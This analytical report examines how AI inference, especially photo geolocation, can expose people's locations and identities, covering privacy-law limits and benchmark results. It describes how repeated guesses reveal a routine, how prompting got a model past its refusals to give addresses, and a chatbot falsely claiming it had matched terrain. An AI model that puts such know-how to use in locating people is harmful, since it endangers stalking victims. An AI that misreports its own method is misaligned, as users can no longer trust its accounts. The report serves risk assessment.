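A visit to a clinic, a shelter or a place of worship can reveal something the visitor has told nobody. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the data broker Kochava in August 2022, alleging that its location data from hundreds of millions of phones could be used to trace people to such places. The FTC also alleged that Kochava had collected names and home addresses and linked them to precise locations. A proposed settlement in May 2026 would ban the company from selling data about sensitive locations without consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). Yale Journal on Regulation lists stigma, stalking, discrimination, job loss and violence as possible consequences of such exposure.

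The Kochava case is about what buyers could have done with the data. In July 2021 a buyer, the small Catholic news outlet The Pillar, used supposedly anonymous phone data to link Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill to gay bars and the dating app Grindr. Burrill, who as general secretary was the top administrator of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, resigned before The Pillar published its article (Axios, *Top U.S. Catholic Church official resigns*, 2021). Both cases involved recorded locations and no reported AI inference.

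The precision needed to show which place someone visited depends on how close the other buildings are. If a clinic is 40 m from a bakery, a guess must be accurate to about 20 m to tell which of them the person visited, but 200 m may be enough if the clinic stands alone at the edge of town. The number of people living nearby hardly matters when someone posted the picture under their own name.

A test for this harm would also need a list of sensitive places, which would be hard to agree on. Kochava's chief executive, Charles Manning, has long complained that the FTC never clearly defined "sensitive location data", according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive Data Without Consent*. His complaint is self-interested, but a developer that used the same phrase in a threshold would have the same problem. Whether a place is sensitive also depends on who visits it, since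 a bar that is ordinary for most of its customers was ruinous for Burrill.

### Losing a pseudonym

The phone data had no name on it. The Pillar reported that one device had sent Grindr signals almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020, from both Burrill's office and his residence. Anyone who knew where he lived and worked could have looked for a device that appeared at both places. Golle and Partridge found this combination of home and work locations highly revealing. Once someone links a device to a named person, the rest of its record is linked to that person too.

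For an anonymous writer, the size of the candidate pool matters more than distance. Suppose a hospital with 3,000 employees wants to know who writes a critical blog about its wards. A model infers from the posts that the writer works nights (one employee in five), is a nurse in her thirties (one in ten) and grew up abroad (one in six). If these traits are independent, 3,000 / (5 × 10 × 6) = 10 employees have all three. The hospital can ask those employees' managers who has been complaining. A stranger without the staff list would learn little from the same clues.

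The hospital didn't need geolocation because it already knew where the writer worked. A threshold for this harm would have to specify a pool of candidates, a level of recall and perhaps the cost of unmasking an account. It would also have to account for misidentification, which could lead the hospital to dismiss the wrong nurse.

### Unfair treatment because of an inferred trait

In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez, so his wife had to buy it. A TransUnion credit report had marked him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, without using AI, and the match was wrong. The dispute reached the US Supreme Court in 2021 as *TransUnion v. Ramirez*.

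Accuracy gives people limited protection against discrimination. An inference about someone's religion or pregnancy can lose them a job whether or not it is correct, and false positives are common when a trait is rare. Better models make fewer mistakes, but employers and lenders may also be more willing to act on the results. If a model's error rate halves and three times as many employers act on its results, the number of people harmed by mistakes rises by half.

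People sometimes infer a trait from where someone lives. A lender who treats everyone from one district as a poor risk needs to know only the district, so a guess several kilometres off can be enough. A threshold for this harm has to start with the decision somebody will make, because we can't tell from the model's score whether anyone will use its output to turn people away.

### When a rough guess is enough

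The person most likely to search for a victim of domestic abuse is someone who knows her well. Suppose she has moved to a town of 20,000 people, and her former partner learns only its name. He already knows that she swims, that their son is seven and what car she drives. The town has one pool and three primary schools. He can wait by the school gate and follow her home, so he doesn't need her address. He can recognise her whether a circle around her contains 157 people or 15,700.

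A Florida case shows how someone can use knowledge of a person's routine to plan a killing. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had noted her hobbies and the places she often went, and he described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and alerted the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty. He already knew where she would be, and there is no suggestion that the chatbot helped him locate her.

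A stranger can learn a routine from repeated guesses, even poor ones. Imagine that a woman posts twelve pictures from the streets around her gym, always on Tuesday evenings. Suppose a model places each picture within 1 km of the truth with a probability of 23.7%, the best Claude result in Anthropic's photograph test. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the twelve guesses are that close is

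1 − 0.763<sup>12</sup> − 12 × 0.237 × 0.763<sup>11</sup> ≈ 82%.

The bad guesses may be scattered across several countries, so two that agree will stand out. The stranger then has a neighbourhood, a day and an hour, and there may be only one gym nearby. (The errors would not be fully independent in practice. If all twelve pictures show the same misleading shop sign, all twelve guesses may be wrong together, and they will agree with one another.)

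A test that scores each photograph separately misses this danger. A better test would give the model a whole account and ask where the account's owner can regularly be found. The result could also depend on what the attacker knows, so the test could be run once with the pictures alone and once adding the facts a former partner would know.

### Is exposure itself a harm?

The discussion so far has assumed that an inference causes harm only when somebody uses it. People dispute whether the exposure itself is also a harm, and the answer can change a threshold substantially.

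American courts have often found no concrete harm when personal information was not disclosed to others. In the TransUnion case, the Supreme Court held that people could sue if the company had sent false terrorist alerts about them to businesses. Another 6,332 people had the same alert in their files, but the Court held that they had suffered no concrete harm because TransUnion had not sent it to anyone. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 2018 about a car park that had printed too many details of a customer's bank card on his receipt, because he had not shown that anyone except his lawyers had seen it.

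Home addresses get little protection either. Citron and Solove find that because an address is usually available somewhere already, courts rarely treat publishing it as harmful unless the person has worked hard to keep it hidden. In one exception, an anti-abortion group published personal details of doctors, some of whom were later murdered, and an appeals court sided with the surviving doctors, who feared for their safety.

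Citron and Solove argue that courts define harm too narrowly. Harms too small for a court to notice can be serious when millions of people suffer them, they say. They also count risk as a harm, since people pay for insurance to avoid it, and fear as a harm even if no attack follows. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) offers some evidence that people experience exposure this way. Its participants described losing their sense of psychological safety, which the paper adds to Citron and Solove's list of harms. Regulators have been more willing than courts to act before anyone is hurt. The FTC has taken action against companies for weak security without waiting for a breach, and its case against Kochava survived a motion to dismiss in February 2024, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026).

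Courts distinguish between a file nobody sees and one that reaches somebody, and that distinction is still useful for setting a threshold. A model that works out an address during a laboratory test has not harmed the resident. Once it gives the address to a person looking for her, she may have to move, even if that person never comes.

In the first section's invented calculation, a limit of ten additional assault victims a year allowed a model to raise the share of searchers who get within 100 m of a stranger's home from 5% to 25%. With 1,000 searchers a year, strangers would also find the homes of 200 more people. If each of these 200 people counts as a victim and the limit stays at ten, the threshold falls from 25% to 6%. If exposure counts as a lesser harm, the threshold would be somewhere between 6% and 25%, depending on how many exposures society regards as equivalent to one assault.

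## Limits that privacy law already sets

A law that gives location data special protection has to define how precise the data must be, and a rule that lets hospitals share anonymous records has to define how anonymous the records must be. A developer could use these limits to set a capability threshold. But lawmakers wrote most of them for data that a company holds or sells, whereas a model produces information when a user asks for it.

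### Distances

Several American laws protect location data more strongly when it places someone within a certain radius. The numbers of people in the table are based on the same city and farmland densities as before.

| Law | Radius | In metres | City district | Farmland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, Oregon, Virginia | 1,750 feet | 533 m | about 4,470 people | about 18 |
| California | 1,850 feet | 564 m | about 4,990 | about 20 |
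| US Justice Department rule | 1,000 m | 1,000 m | about 15,700 | about 63 |

All of these limits are in force, but they trigger different duties. Since July 2026, Virginia has banned companies from selling such data even if the customer consents, according to Paul Hastings' *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High-Risk Activities*. Proskauer describes a similar ban in Oregon that began in January 2026. EFF, a digital rights group, also lists bans in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, for a total of five states.

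Californians can only tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive personal information. The state's definition of that information appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), a failed bill to amend other parts of the state's privacy law. The governor vetoed a bill to ban the sale of sensitive personal information, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

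The Justice Department's national security rule bars Americans from knowingly selling location data on more than 1,000 US devices in a 12-month period to buyers tied to countries such as China and Russia. The current text is in *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

California's definition includes no explanation for the 1,850-foot radius. A circle of that radius covers 0.999 km², so the drafters may have been aiming for one square kilometre, but that is a guess. A separate California law protecting people at family planning centres uses the same distance in its definitions, as reprinted by Counsel Stack. Nobody seems to have asked whether protecting clinic visits requires a different distance from preventing other privacy harms.

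The Justice Department did explain its choice of 1,000 m, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). Phones offer app developers accuracy settings of 10, 100, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 m or more. The Department judged that data coarser than 100 m still posed an unacceptable risk, and that 1,000 m best balanced that risk against current practice.

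The Department's supporting evidence includes an advertising trade group's guidance that a company can make location data imprecise by storing only an area of 800,000 m². A circle of that size has a radius of about 505 m, so the trade group would consider some location data imprecise that the Department calls precise.

The threshold of 1,000 devices has even weaker support. The Department weighed the risks of each kind of data, chose among orders of magnitude and twice asked the public for evidence, but commenters sent only the numbers they preferred. The Department also found no sign that choosing 100 instead of 1,000 would change the economic effects. A developer that can show which harm its own threshold prevents would have a better justification than the Department had for this one.

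These limits also judge each location separately. California's circle is about as large as the 1 km² resolution of the phone records that Farzanehfar and colleagues studied, in which four points singled out nearly everyone. A broker could make every point slightly coarser than the limit, so that none of them counted as "precise geolocation", and most of the traces would probably still be unique. (Coarser location data can still be personal information in California, with weaker protection.)

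The 1,000 m limit is practical for testing models because researchers already report the share of predictions within 1 km. The state limits are similar in practice. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that coordinates with three decimal places are accurate to about 111 m, well inside the limits, and puts the effective cut-off for coordinates at 1.1 km.

The laws set a distance but not how often a model's answers must fall within it, so anyone who uses that distance as a threshold still has to choose a success rate. The laws were written with devices in mind, and a phone can usually estimate roughly how far off its position may be. The best Claude model in Anthropic's photograph test came within 1 km about one time in four, and it is unclear whether such an uncertain answer "identifies" a location within 1,000 m.

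### Group sizes and probabilities

Unlike the location laws, which set a distance, the US health privacy rule sets a minimum population. Under eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a hospital can make records anonymous by removing listed identifiers, including names, most dates and nearly all geographic detail. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people.

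A population limit adjusts for density, which a fixed radius does not. A circle containing 20,000 people has a radius of about 1.1 km in the city district and about 18 km on the farmland. As a threshold for models, though, 20,000 people would be very strict, because a guess that only named the right small town would cross it.

A hospital can instead ask a statistical expert to certify that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert must consider what an expected recipient could do with the records and other reasonably available information. The rule doesn't define "very small" numerically, but HealthBlawg's *OCR Releases HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance on De-Identifying PHI* (2012) reprints official guidance from that year with examples of low and high risk. In the low-risk example, year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04% of Americans, or 132,000 people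 in a population of 330 million. In the high-risk example, full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code are unique for over half of Americans.

Organisations that publish health statistics often set a minimum cell size, the smallest group that a table may show. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, does not allow cells of one to ten people. Someone guessing at random which person in a group of 11 is a particular patient has a one in 11 chance of being right, or about 9%. The European Medicines Agency has used 0.09 as its limit for the risk of identifying a patient in published clinical reports.

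The hospital blogger's group of ten falls just short of that minimum. Minimum cell sizes work best against a searcher with no other information, so an eleventh colleague would have done little to protect her from an employer who could question the group's managers.

California's law uses a much higher figure. It defines a "probabilistic identifier" as one that identifies a person or device with a certainty of "more probable than not", which means above 50%. Nine in ten of the links made by the method that matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles were correct, which is well above both 9% and 50%. The 0.04% is the share of a population that is unique, not the chance that a particular guess is right, so it can't be compared with the other two figures.

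### A test that moves with technology

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to a person who can be identified, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for this. The test in its preamble covers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. The factors listed there include the cost of identification, the time it takes, the technology available and technological developments.

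The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, makes this more concrete with a *motivated intruder test*. An organisation imagines a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in its data. The intruder starts with no prior knowledge, but can search the internet and public records and ask people questions. The test assumes no specialist skills, such as hacking, and no burglary. If the intruder would probably succeed, the data is not anonymous.

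Suppose a travel site holds 10,000 anonymous hotel reviews, and an investigator needs four hours at $50 an hour to trace each author. Tracing them all would cost $2 million, which nobody would spend to identify hotel reviewers. If a model can do it for $2 a review, the total falls to $20,000, and a marketing firm might pay. The site may then hold personal data, even though neither the reviews nor the law has changed. A model also supplies some of the specialist skill that the motivated intruder test assumes an intruder lacks.

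A developer that releases a better model can therefore change other organisations' legal duties. This suggests a threshold based on marginal risk. The developer would give the motivated intruder the new model and check whether they can now identify people they could not identify with existing tools. The result would be valid only for a limited time, because the same model becomes more useful as it gets cheaper to run.

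The test can miss harm from people who break the law. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it. If lawmakers banned people from unmasking anonymous writers, more writing might count as anonymous, even though a stalker would ignore the ban.

The Justice Department avoided the problem by covering bulk data even when a company has anonymised it. It gave as one reason that advances in technology make such data increasingly possible to re-identify (Federal Register, 2024).

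### Is a guess personal data?

Under the GDPR, an inference about an identifiable person can be personal data whether or not it is correct. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that personal data covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts. People therefore have some protection against wrong inferences, which matters when the harm depends on what an employer or lender believes.

The harder issue has been whether an ordinary fact becomes sensitive when someone can infer a sensitive one from it. In August 2022 the Court ruled on a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish declarations of their private interests online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could infer an official's sexual orientation, and the Court held that publishing them counted as processing sensitive data. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it treated orders for medicines as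 health data even though the customer might have been buying them for somebody else. Read broadly, these rulings make almost any data sensitive once models are good enough at inference, since even a photograph of a living room may suggest a religion.

The September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* limits the first half of the test, whether the person is identifiable. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them, but that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. Those means could now include a language model that recognises a writer from the text of a comment,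 without the codes.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went well beyond a technical amendment. The existing definition applies unless the European Parliament and the Council both agree to the change.

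American law is less consistent. California's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. Since July 2026, Maryland has counted some inferred facts as sensitive data, according to Paul Hastings. The Justice Department, however, said in 2024 that the data its rule covers does not include "inferences on their own".

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned marketing or using systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data, such as their faces, to work out their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their religious, philosophical or political views, or whether they belong to a trade union. There are exceptions, including some for law enforcement. The ban doesn't cover inferring someone's health, or inferring their religion from their writing or bookshelves.

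### Whom the rules reach

These rules apply most clearly to developers when a model repeats personal data from its training. The Justice Department gives the example of a company whose chatbot can reproduce the health records it was trained on. The company breaks the rule if it knowingly licenses the chatbot to its Chinese parent. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) explains that California amended its definition in January 2025 so that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. That wording might also cover a model that infers an address it never saw, but it appears in a list of storage formats, which suggests that lawmakers had stored data in mind.

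A developer that runs a model as an online service also handles the user's photograph and the model's answer. The GDPR probably applies if either concerns an identifiable person. American location laws apply less clearly. California's covers data "derived from a device", which might include a photograph from a phone but is unlikely to include a guess based on a writer's dialect. Virginia's requires information "derived from technology" that "directly" identifies a location, according to Regulatory Oversight. The first draft of the Justice Department's rule covered only locations based on electronic signals or motion sensors. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, asked the department to drop that restriction so that the definition would cover new technologies, and the final rule does not contain it.

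Companies that use models have duties too. An employer in Europe that infers an employee's pregnancy is processing sensitive data, whoever built the model. California's rules on automated decisions, in force since January 2026, are narrower. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) limits them to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't cover a decision if a manager understands the model's output, reviews it with the other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise, even if the employee loses her job.

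Privacy law protects least against a violent former partner searching for his victim. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which probably includes his search. California's law applies only to businesses, and the state sale bans apply only to sellers. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer to find the victim from a photograph, the developer never receives the photograph and no company handles the answer. Criminal stalking law still applies to him, but it usually takes effect only after he has acted. The developer could intervene only before it published the weights, and none of these laws required it to test how well the model could find someone.

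## Measuring how precisely models locate photographs

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 located 61% of the photographs in one collection to within 1 km, but 19% of those in another, so anyone who sets a threshold on such a score has to know which photographs were used to measure it.

### How a model works out a location

Phones often write coordinates into the image file, and anyone with the original file can read them. If the file has no coordinates, a searcher can look for a copy of the picture online. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* explains that tools such as Google's image search and TinEye turn an image's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for matches in a database. This can identify a well-known press photograph, but a newly posted snapshot may have no match.

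A *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text, can locate a photograph without coordinates or another copy of it. It has learned from its training data which alphabets, roof shapes and roadside trees are found in which regions, and it combines whatever it recognises in the picture. OpenAI's o3 named the right city for 27% of photographs both before and after Zhang, Wu and colleagues falsified the location data in the image files (*GEO-Detective*, 2025).

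Models differ in the clues they pursue. For 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet, known in English as The Paper, showed several models a seaside photograph from Chile. ChatGPT noticed a pier, searched the web and found a government decree that mentioned a pier, a waterfront walk and a boathouse at Porvenir. Google's Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form where strong, moist winds cross mountains near a coast. (A model's account of its own method can be wrong. ChatGPT acknowledged after the test that it had not really matched any photograph against Google Earth's 3D terrain.)

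Some clues narrow the location far more than others. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) classifies the clues that Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned while locating 300 street panoramas. The model mentioned building style for 97% of the panoramas. Its guesses were closest, on average, when it mentioned a station, bus stop or airport, and next closest when it mentioned text. They were far off when it mentioned vehicles, whose number plates Google Street View blurs.

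About half of the guesses were within 1 km, but the mean error was 141 km. Zhang and Cheng suspect that the model either finds a decisive clue or relies on a general impression that fits several distant places. For example, a Spanish colonial façade could be in Mexico City, Lima or Madrid. If they are right, a model can become more dangerous by finding decisive clues in a few more photographs, even if its typical guess stays poor.

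### Anthropic's 6,000 photographs

Anthropic published its photograph test in September 2026. The pictures came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and had precise coordinates that the models could not see. Anthropic removed images that nobody could locate, such as drawings and extreme close-ups, and sampled the rest by continent. The models had no search engine or other tools.

| Model | Median error | Share within 1 km |
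|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

The gaps between models depend on which of the two measures is used. Mythos Preview's median error is a tenth of Sonnet 5's, but it places only 2.4 times as many photographs within 1 km. Kimi K3 ties with Sonnet 5 on median error but places 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km, almost as many as Opus 5. A developer who judged Kimi K3 by its median error would badly underestimate how often it places a photograph within 1 km.

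Median error is a misleading measure here. If a model places fewer than half of the photographs within 1 km, its median error is more than 1 km. The dangerous guesses are all in the more accurate half, and the median can be the same whether the model's best guesses are off by 30 km or 30 m.

Flickr photographs have been online for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Anthropic repeated the test with photographs from after the models' training cutoff and reported a similar distribution of results.

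### Are models better than people?

Anthropic argues that the best models are approaching "superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. It had no human results for its own pictures, so it used those from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players mark the location of a Google Street View scene on a map. In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) entered their model of the same name in 458 matches against people. The median error was 151 km for players in the top 0.01%, 174 km for the division below and 1,714 km for the much weaker Gold division. Mythos Preview's 37.0 km is about a quarter of the best players' figure.

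The comparison is unfair in both directions. GeoGuessr players had the advantage of being able to turn around and move along the street, while Anthropic's models saw a single frame. In one comparison by Haas and colleagues, giving their model four views of a place instead of one cut its median error from 131 km to 61 km. But each round of the game is harder than the last, and PIGEON had larger errors in its matches than its 44 km median on a separate set of Street View locations.

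The game also gives players little reason to be exact. Haas and colleagues reverse-engineered its scoring formula, in which *d* is the error distance in kilometres:

score = 5,000 × *e*<sup>−*d*/1,492.7</sup>

A guess 5 km off earns 4,983 points, so players who recognise the town gain almost nothing by finding the street. Their median error therefore shows how well they recognise regions, but it is weak evidence of how close someone could get by spending a whole evening on a particular target.

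Tests that give people and models the same photographs are more informative. Georgia Tech describes one in which some of the world's best geolocators scored 96% and the best of several models, including GPT-5, scored 90%. Those models are more than a generation old, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about newer ones.

The ordinary person is the better comparison for marginal risk, because few people who want to find a stranger are champion geolocators. Luo and colleagues recruited 268 people with less than six months' experience of geolocation and let them search the internet. The participants came within 564 m, the radius in California's privacy law, for 6.0% of photographs. GPT-5 did so for 17.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.7%. On these figures, a model from 2025 adds 11 to 14 percentage points to what an untrained person can do alone. The increase may be smaller for a stalker,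 who will search for longer than someone paid to do an online task.

### Photographs that nobody had published

Postma and Ramalho used 52 photographs that had never been on the internet, to avoid testing models on images from their training data. They asked each model for a single set of coordinates. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the photographs within 1 km of the true location, and the best placed more than half within 25 km, but none could find the exact spot reliably.

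Ten out of 52 is 19%, which is close to Anthropic's results even though Postma and Ramalho had picked harder photographs than in their earlier rounds. But with so few photographs, a model that gets 10 out of 52 could have a true success rate from about 11% to 32%. To measure a rate near 25% to within two percentage points, a tester needs about 1,800 photographs, and collecting that many unpublished ones is slow.

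Postma and Ramalho conclude that people remain necessary, since an investigator can't publish a location that is only probably right. A stalker with many photographs of the same person can accept more failures, because a few good guesses may be enough.

Model rankings also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked first in Bellingcat's test in June 2025, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, but Google's AI Mode had overtaken it by August.

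### The choice of photographs

The two GPT-4.1 scores at the start of this section come from *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, which tested 25 models in 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 61% on pictures resembling social media posts, about 85% of which contained text, and 19% on a mixed set of Flickr photographs. All the scores on the social media collection are whole percentages, so the researchers may have used only 100 of its 1,000 pictures. On street views from around the world, GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% within 100 km, and no model did better.

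Zhang and Cheng also tested models on street views in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro located 49% of them to within 1 km. They chose locations within 10 km of the centres of the world's 1,000 largest cities and joined four views into a panorama. Many of those scenes contain shop signs and stations, whereas a random road may show only tarmac and grass. Their sampling also made it easy to get within 25 km, because a model that recognised the city and guessed its centre would be within 10 km.

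The photographs most relevant to privacy tend to be harder than average. Luo and colleagues took 500 new pictures with iPhones in six parts of California, many of them staged to look like social media posts. Averaged across models, the share within 564 m was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for portraits taken elsewhere, and another three points lower for portraits at home. For pictures in which the scene appeared only as a reflection, as in the case of the Japanese singer, it was 3.5%. A single score for all 500 pictures overstates how well the models locate homes. (The median errors, often below 10 km, also look better than they would in a worldwide test, since every picture came from one state.)

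People can't easily tell by looking at a photograph how hard it will be for a model to locate. Fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 ranked ten photographs by difficulty before testing models on them. They rated a Los Angeles street with a legible bus stop sign the easiest, but Gemini placed it in Japan. All six models and tools located a scene in Spain that the fact-checkers had rated moderately difficult to within 1 km.

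One remedy is to filter a test set by rule. *Not Where You Think* (2026) assembled 525 outdoor photographs, 150 of them residential, and used an automatic score to remove pictures that resembled landmarks. But 319 of the photographs came from two old Flickr test sets, which models may have seen in training, and the researchers collected only 46 by hand. The set also contains no indoor pictures, so it could not test whether a model can identify a home from a photograph of a room, as Raven can.

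### Clues that only the test contains

A model can also score well by recognising the photographer, which most real photographs don't allow. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that many standard tests reward this. It works because people take pictures with the same camera, in the same style and often in the same places. In YFCC4k, a widely used set of 4,536 Flickr photographs, 75% came from photographers whose other work was in the reference data, the geotagged photographs that specialised geolocation systems train on or search.

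Jiang and colleagues removed those photographers' pictures from the database that one such system, GeoRanker, searches. The share of photographs it located within 1 km fell to 12.1%, compared with 25.1% when they removed the same number of pictures mostly at random. General-purpose models don't search the database, so their scores stayed the same. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from third place to first, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rose from fifth to second. For a target whose pictures are not in the database, the original ranking had wrongly made specialised tools look more dangerous than ordinary chatbots.

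Using a simple method that copies the location of the most similar picture, Jiang and colleagues found 568 photographs whose best match was by the same photographer. In 78% of those cases, the copied location was within 1 km of the true one. Someone who has posted geotagged holiday pictures has given an attacker the same kind of help. A fair test of an attacker without auxiliary information should exclude other pictures by the same photographer, but a test where the attacker is a former partner should perhaps include them.

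Of 5,000 street-level photographs that Jiang and colleagues used, 274 had readable GPS coordinates printed on them. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 348 of the 5,000 within 1 km. If it simply read the coordinates in all 274, it located only 74 of the remaining photographs that closely, or 1.6% of them. The results of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, suggest that models did read the coordinates. It placed 4.4% of the photographs within 1 km and only 4.9% within 25 km, as would happen if it read the coordinates in some photographs and had little idea where the others were taken. On the Flickr photographs, the two shares were much further apart, at 1.7% and 12.0%.

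Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the two leading models had memorised the coordinates of the Flickr photographs. A model that had memorised them would often guess within 10 m of the true location, but each model did this for fewer than 0.6% of the photographs. The check can't rule out that a model had seen one of the photographs with a caption naming the street. If a model instead recognised the street from other people's pictures, an attacker could use that knowledge to locate a new photograph too.

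### Which distance, and which score

The same Flickr test shows how much depends on the distance a threshold names.

| Within | Gemini-3.8-Flash | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 m | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| 1 km | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| 25 km | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| 200 km | 54.9% | 40.3% |

Gemini-3.8-Flash places about a quarter of the photographs in the right neighbourhood, but fewer than one in 12 within 100 m. It would fall well below the first section's hypothetical threshold of 25% of residential photographs within 100 m. However, 41% of its guesses would be precise enough for a former partner who needs only the right town.

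Average scores hide these differences. Under the GeoGuessr formula, a model that placed 40% of photographs within 100 m and missed the rest by 1,500 km would average about 3,100 points. A model that missed every photograph by 300 km would average about 4,090, even though none of its guesses would be close enough to locate someone's home.

In the Chinese fact-checkers' small test, the ranking of the tools depended on the measure used. They tested ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country. ChatGPT had the lowest median error, 0.39 km, and placed six of the ten within 1 km. GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao were less precise on most pictures but had higher GeoGuessr totals because their results were more consistent. The fact-checkers ran each tool only once, so the test is weak evidence of which is best, but the ranking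 reversed when the same guesses were scored differently.

Postma and Ramalho added a logarithmic score, which distinguishes better between good guesses. But it also gives full credit for reducing an error from 500 km to 50 km, an improvement that seldom helps anyone find a person.

Luo and colleagues combined the median error, the mean error and the share of photographs a model answers into a single score, measured in bits of information. GPT-4.1 scores 1,647 and GPT-5 scores 1,634, yet GPT-5 places more photographs within 564 m (17.4% against 13.8%). Unlike these averages, the share of photographs placed within a stated distance can be converted into a number of people found.

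That share should count refusals as misses. Otherwise, a model that answers only the easy photographs will seem much more accurate than it is. GPT-4o had the lowest median error (0.40 km) in Luo and colleagues' main comparison because it answered only 13% of the photographs. It placed 6.0% of all the photographs within 564 m, no better than the untrained people did.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability to locate photographs. When Luo and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason about visual clues before answering, it gave an address for 74% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered and placed 11.6% of them within 564 m. Measuring ability therefore requires testing several prompts, because attackers will also try more than one.

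### What tools add

Anthropic's models used only what they had learned, but an attacker would let them search. Zhang and colleagues built an agent called GEO-Detective to test how much searching helps. It uses features such as landmarks and visible text to estimate how hard a photograph is to locate, then chooses a method. It can crop the photograph to informative details, run a reverse image search, or reuse instructions that worked on similar photographs. If the answer lacks a city or the reasoning is weak, it tries another method.

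The gains were small. With o3 as the underlying model, the agent named the right city for 11.7% of 349 difficult Flickr photographs, compared with 9.7% for o3 alone. The share of "unknown" answers fell much more, from 45.8% to 22.6%. The agent therefore attempted about 81 more photographs but got only about seven more right, so the share of attempts that were correct fell from roughly 18% to 15%.

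Reverse image search sometimes reduced accuracy. On photographs of moderate difficulty, o3 named the correct state or region 44.1% of the time without it and 38.1% with it. Zhang and colleagues think similar-looking pictures from other places misled the model.

These results measure how well a model released in 2025 names cities and regions. Tools could help more over the last kilometre, when a model that has already identified the town can compare the photograph with street-level imagery. There is still little evidence for this. In the Chinese test, a program called Geo-Sleuth compared photographs with satellite and street-level images and had a median error of 0.63 km, slightly worse than ChatGPT with ordinary web search. Postma and Ramalho report promising early results from tools that Bellingcat is developing for AI agents. Until somebody tests current models with and without tools on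 the same unpublished photographs, a score obtained without tools is best treated as a low estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

### Knowing which guesses to trust

A model is far more useful for finding people if its stated confidence shows which of its guesses are likely to be right. Suppose two models each place 240 of 1,000 photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. The first reports the same confidence in every guess, so an attacker who acts on all of them goes to the wrong place about three times out of four. The second marks 200 of its guesses as nearly certain, and 180 of those are within 1 km. An attacker who acts only on those 200 goes to the right place nine times out of ten.

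A model is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Few calibration figures exist for geolocation. *GeoGuessBench*, an anonymous website that tested 15 models on 100 street-level photographs, reports that o3 had an average confidence of 69% and named the right country 93% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average confidence of 100% and was right 90% of the time, so its confidence could not be used to identify its mistakes. The site's figures are too few to support a threshold, and a model's confidence about a country is a poor guide to its confidence about a street.

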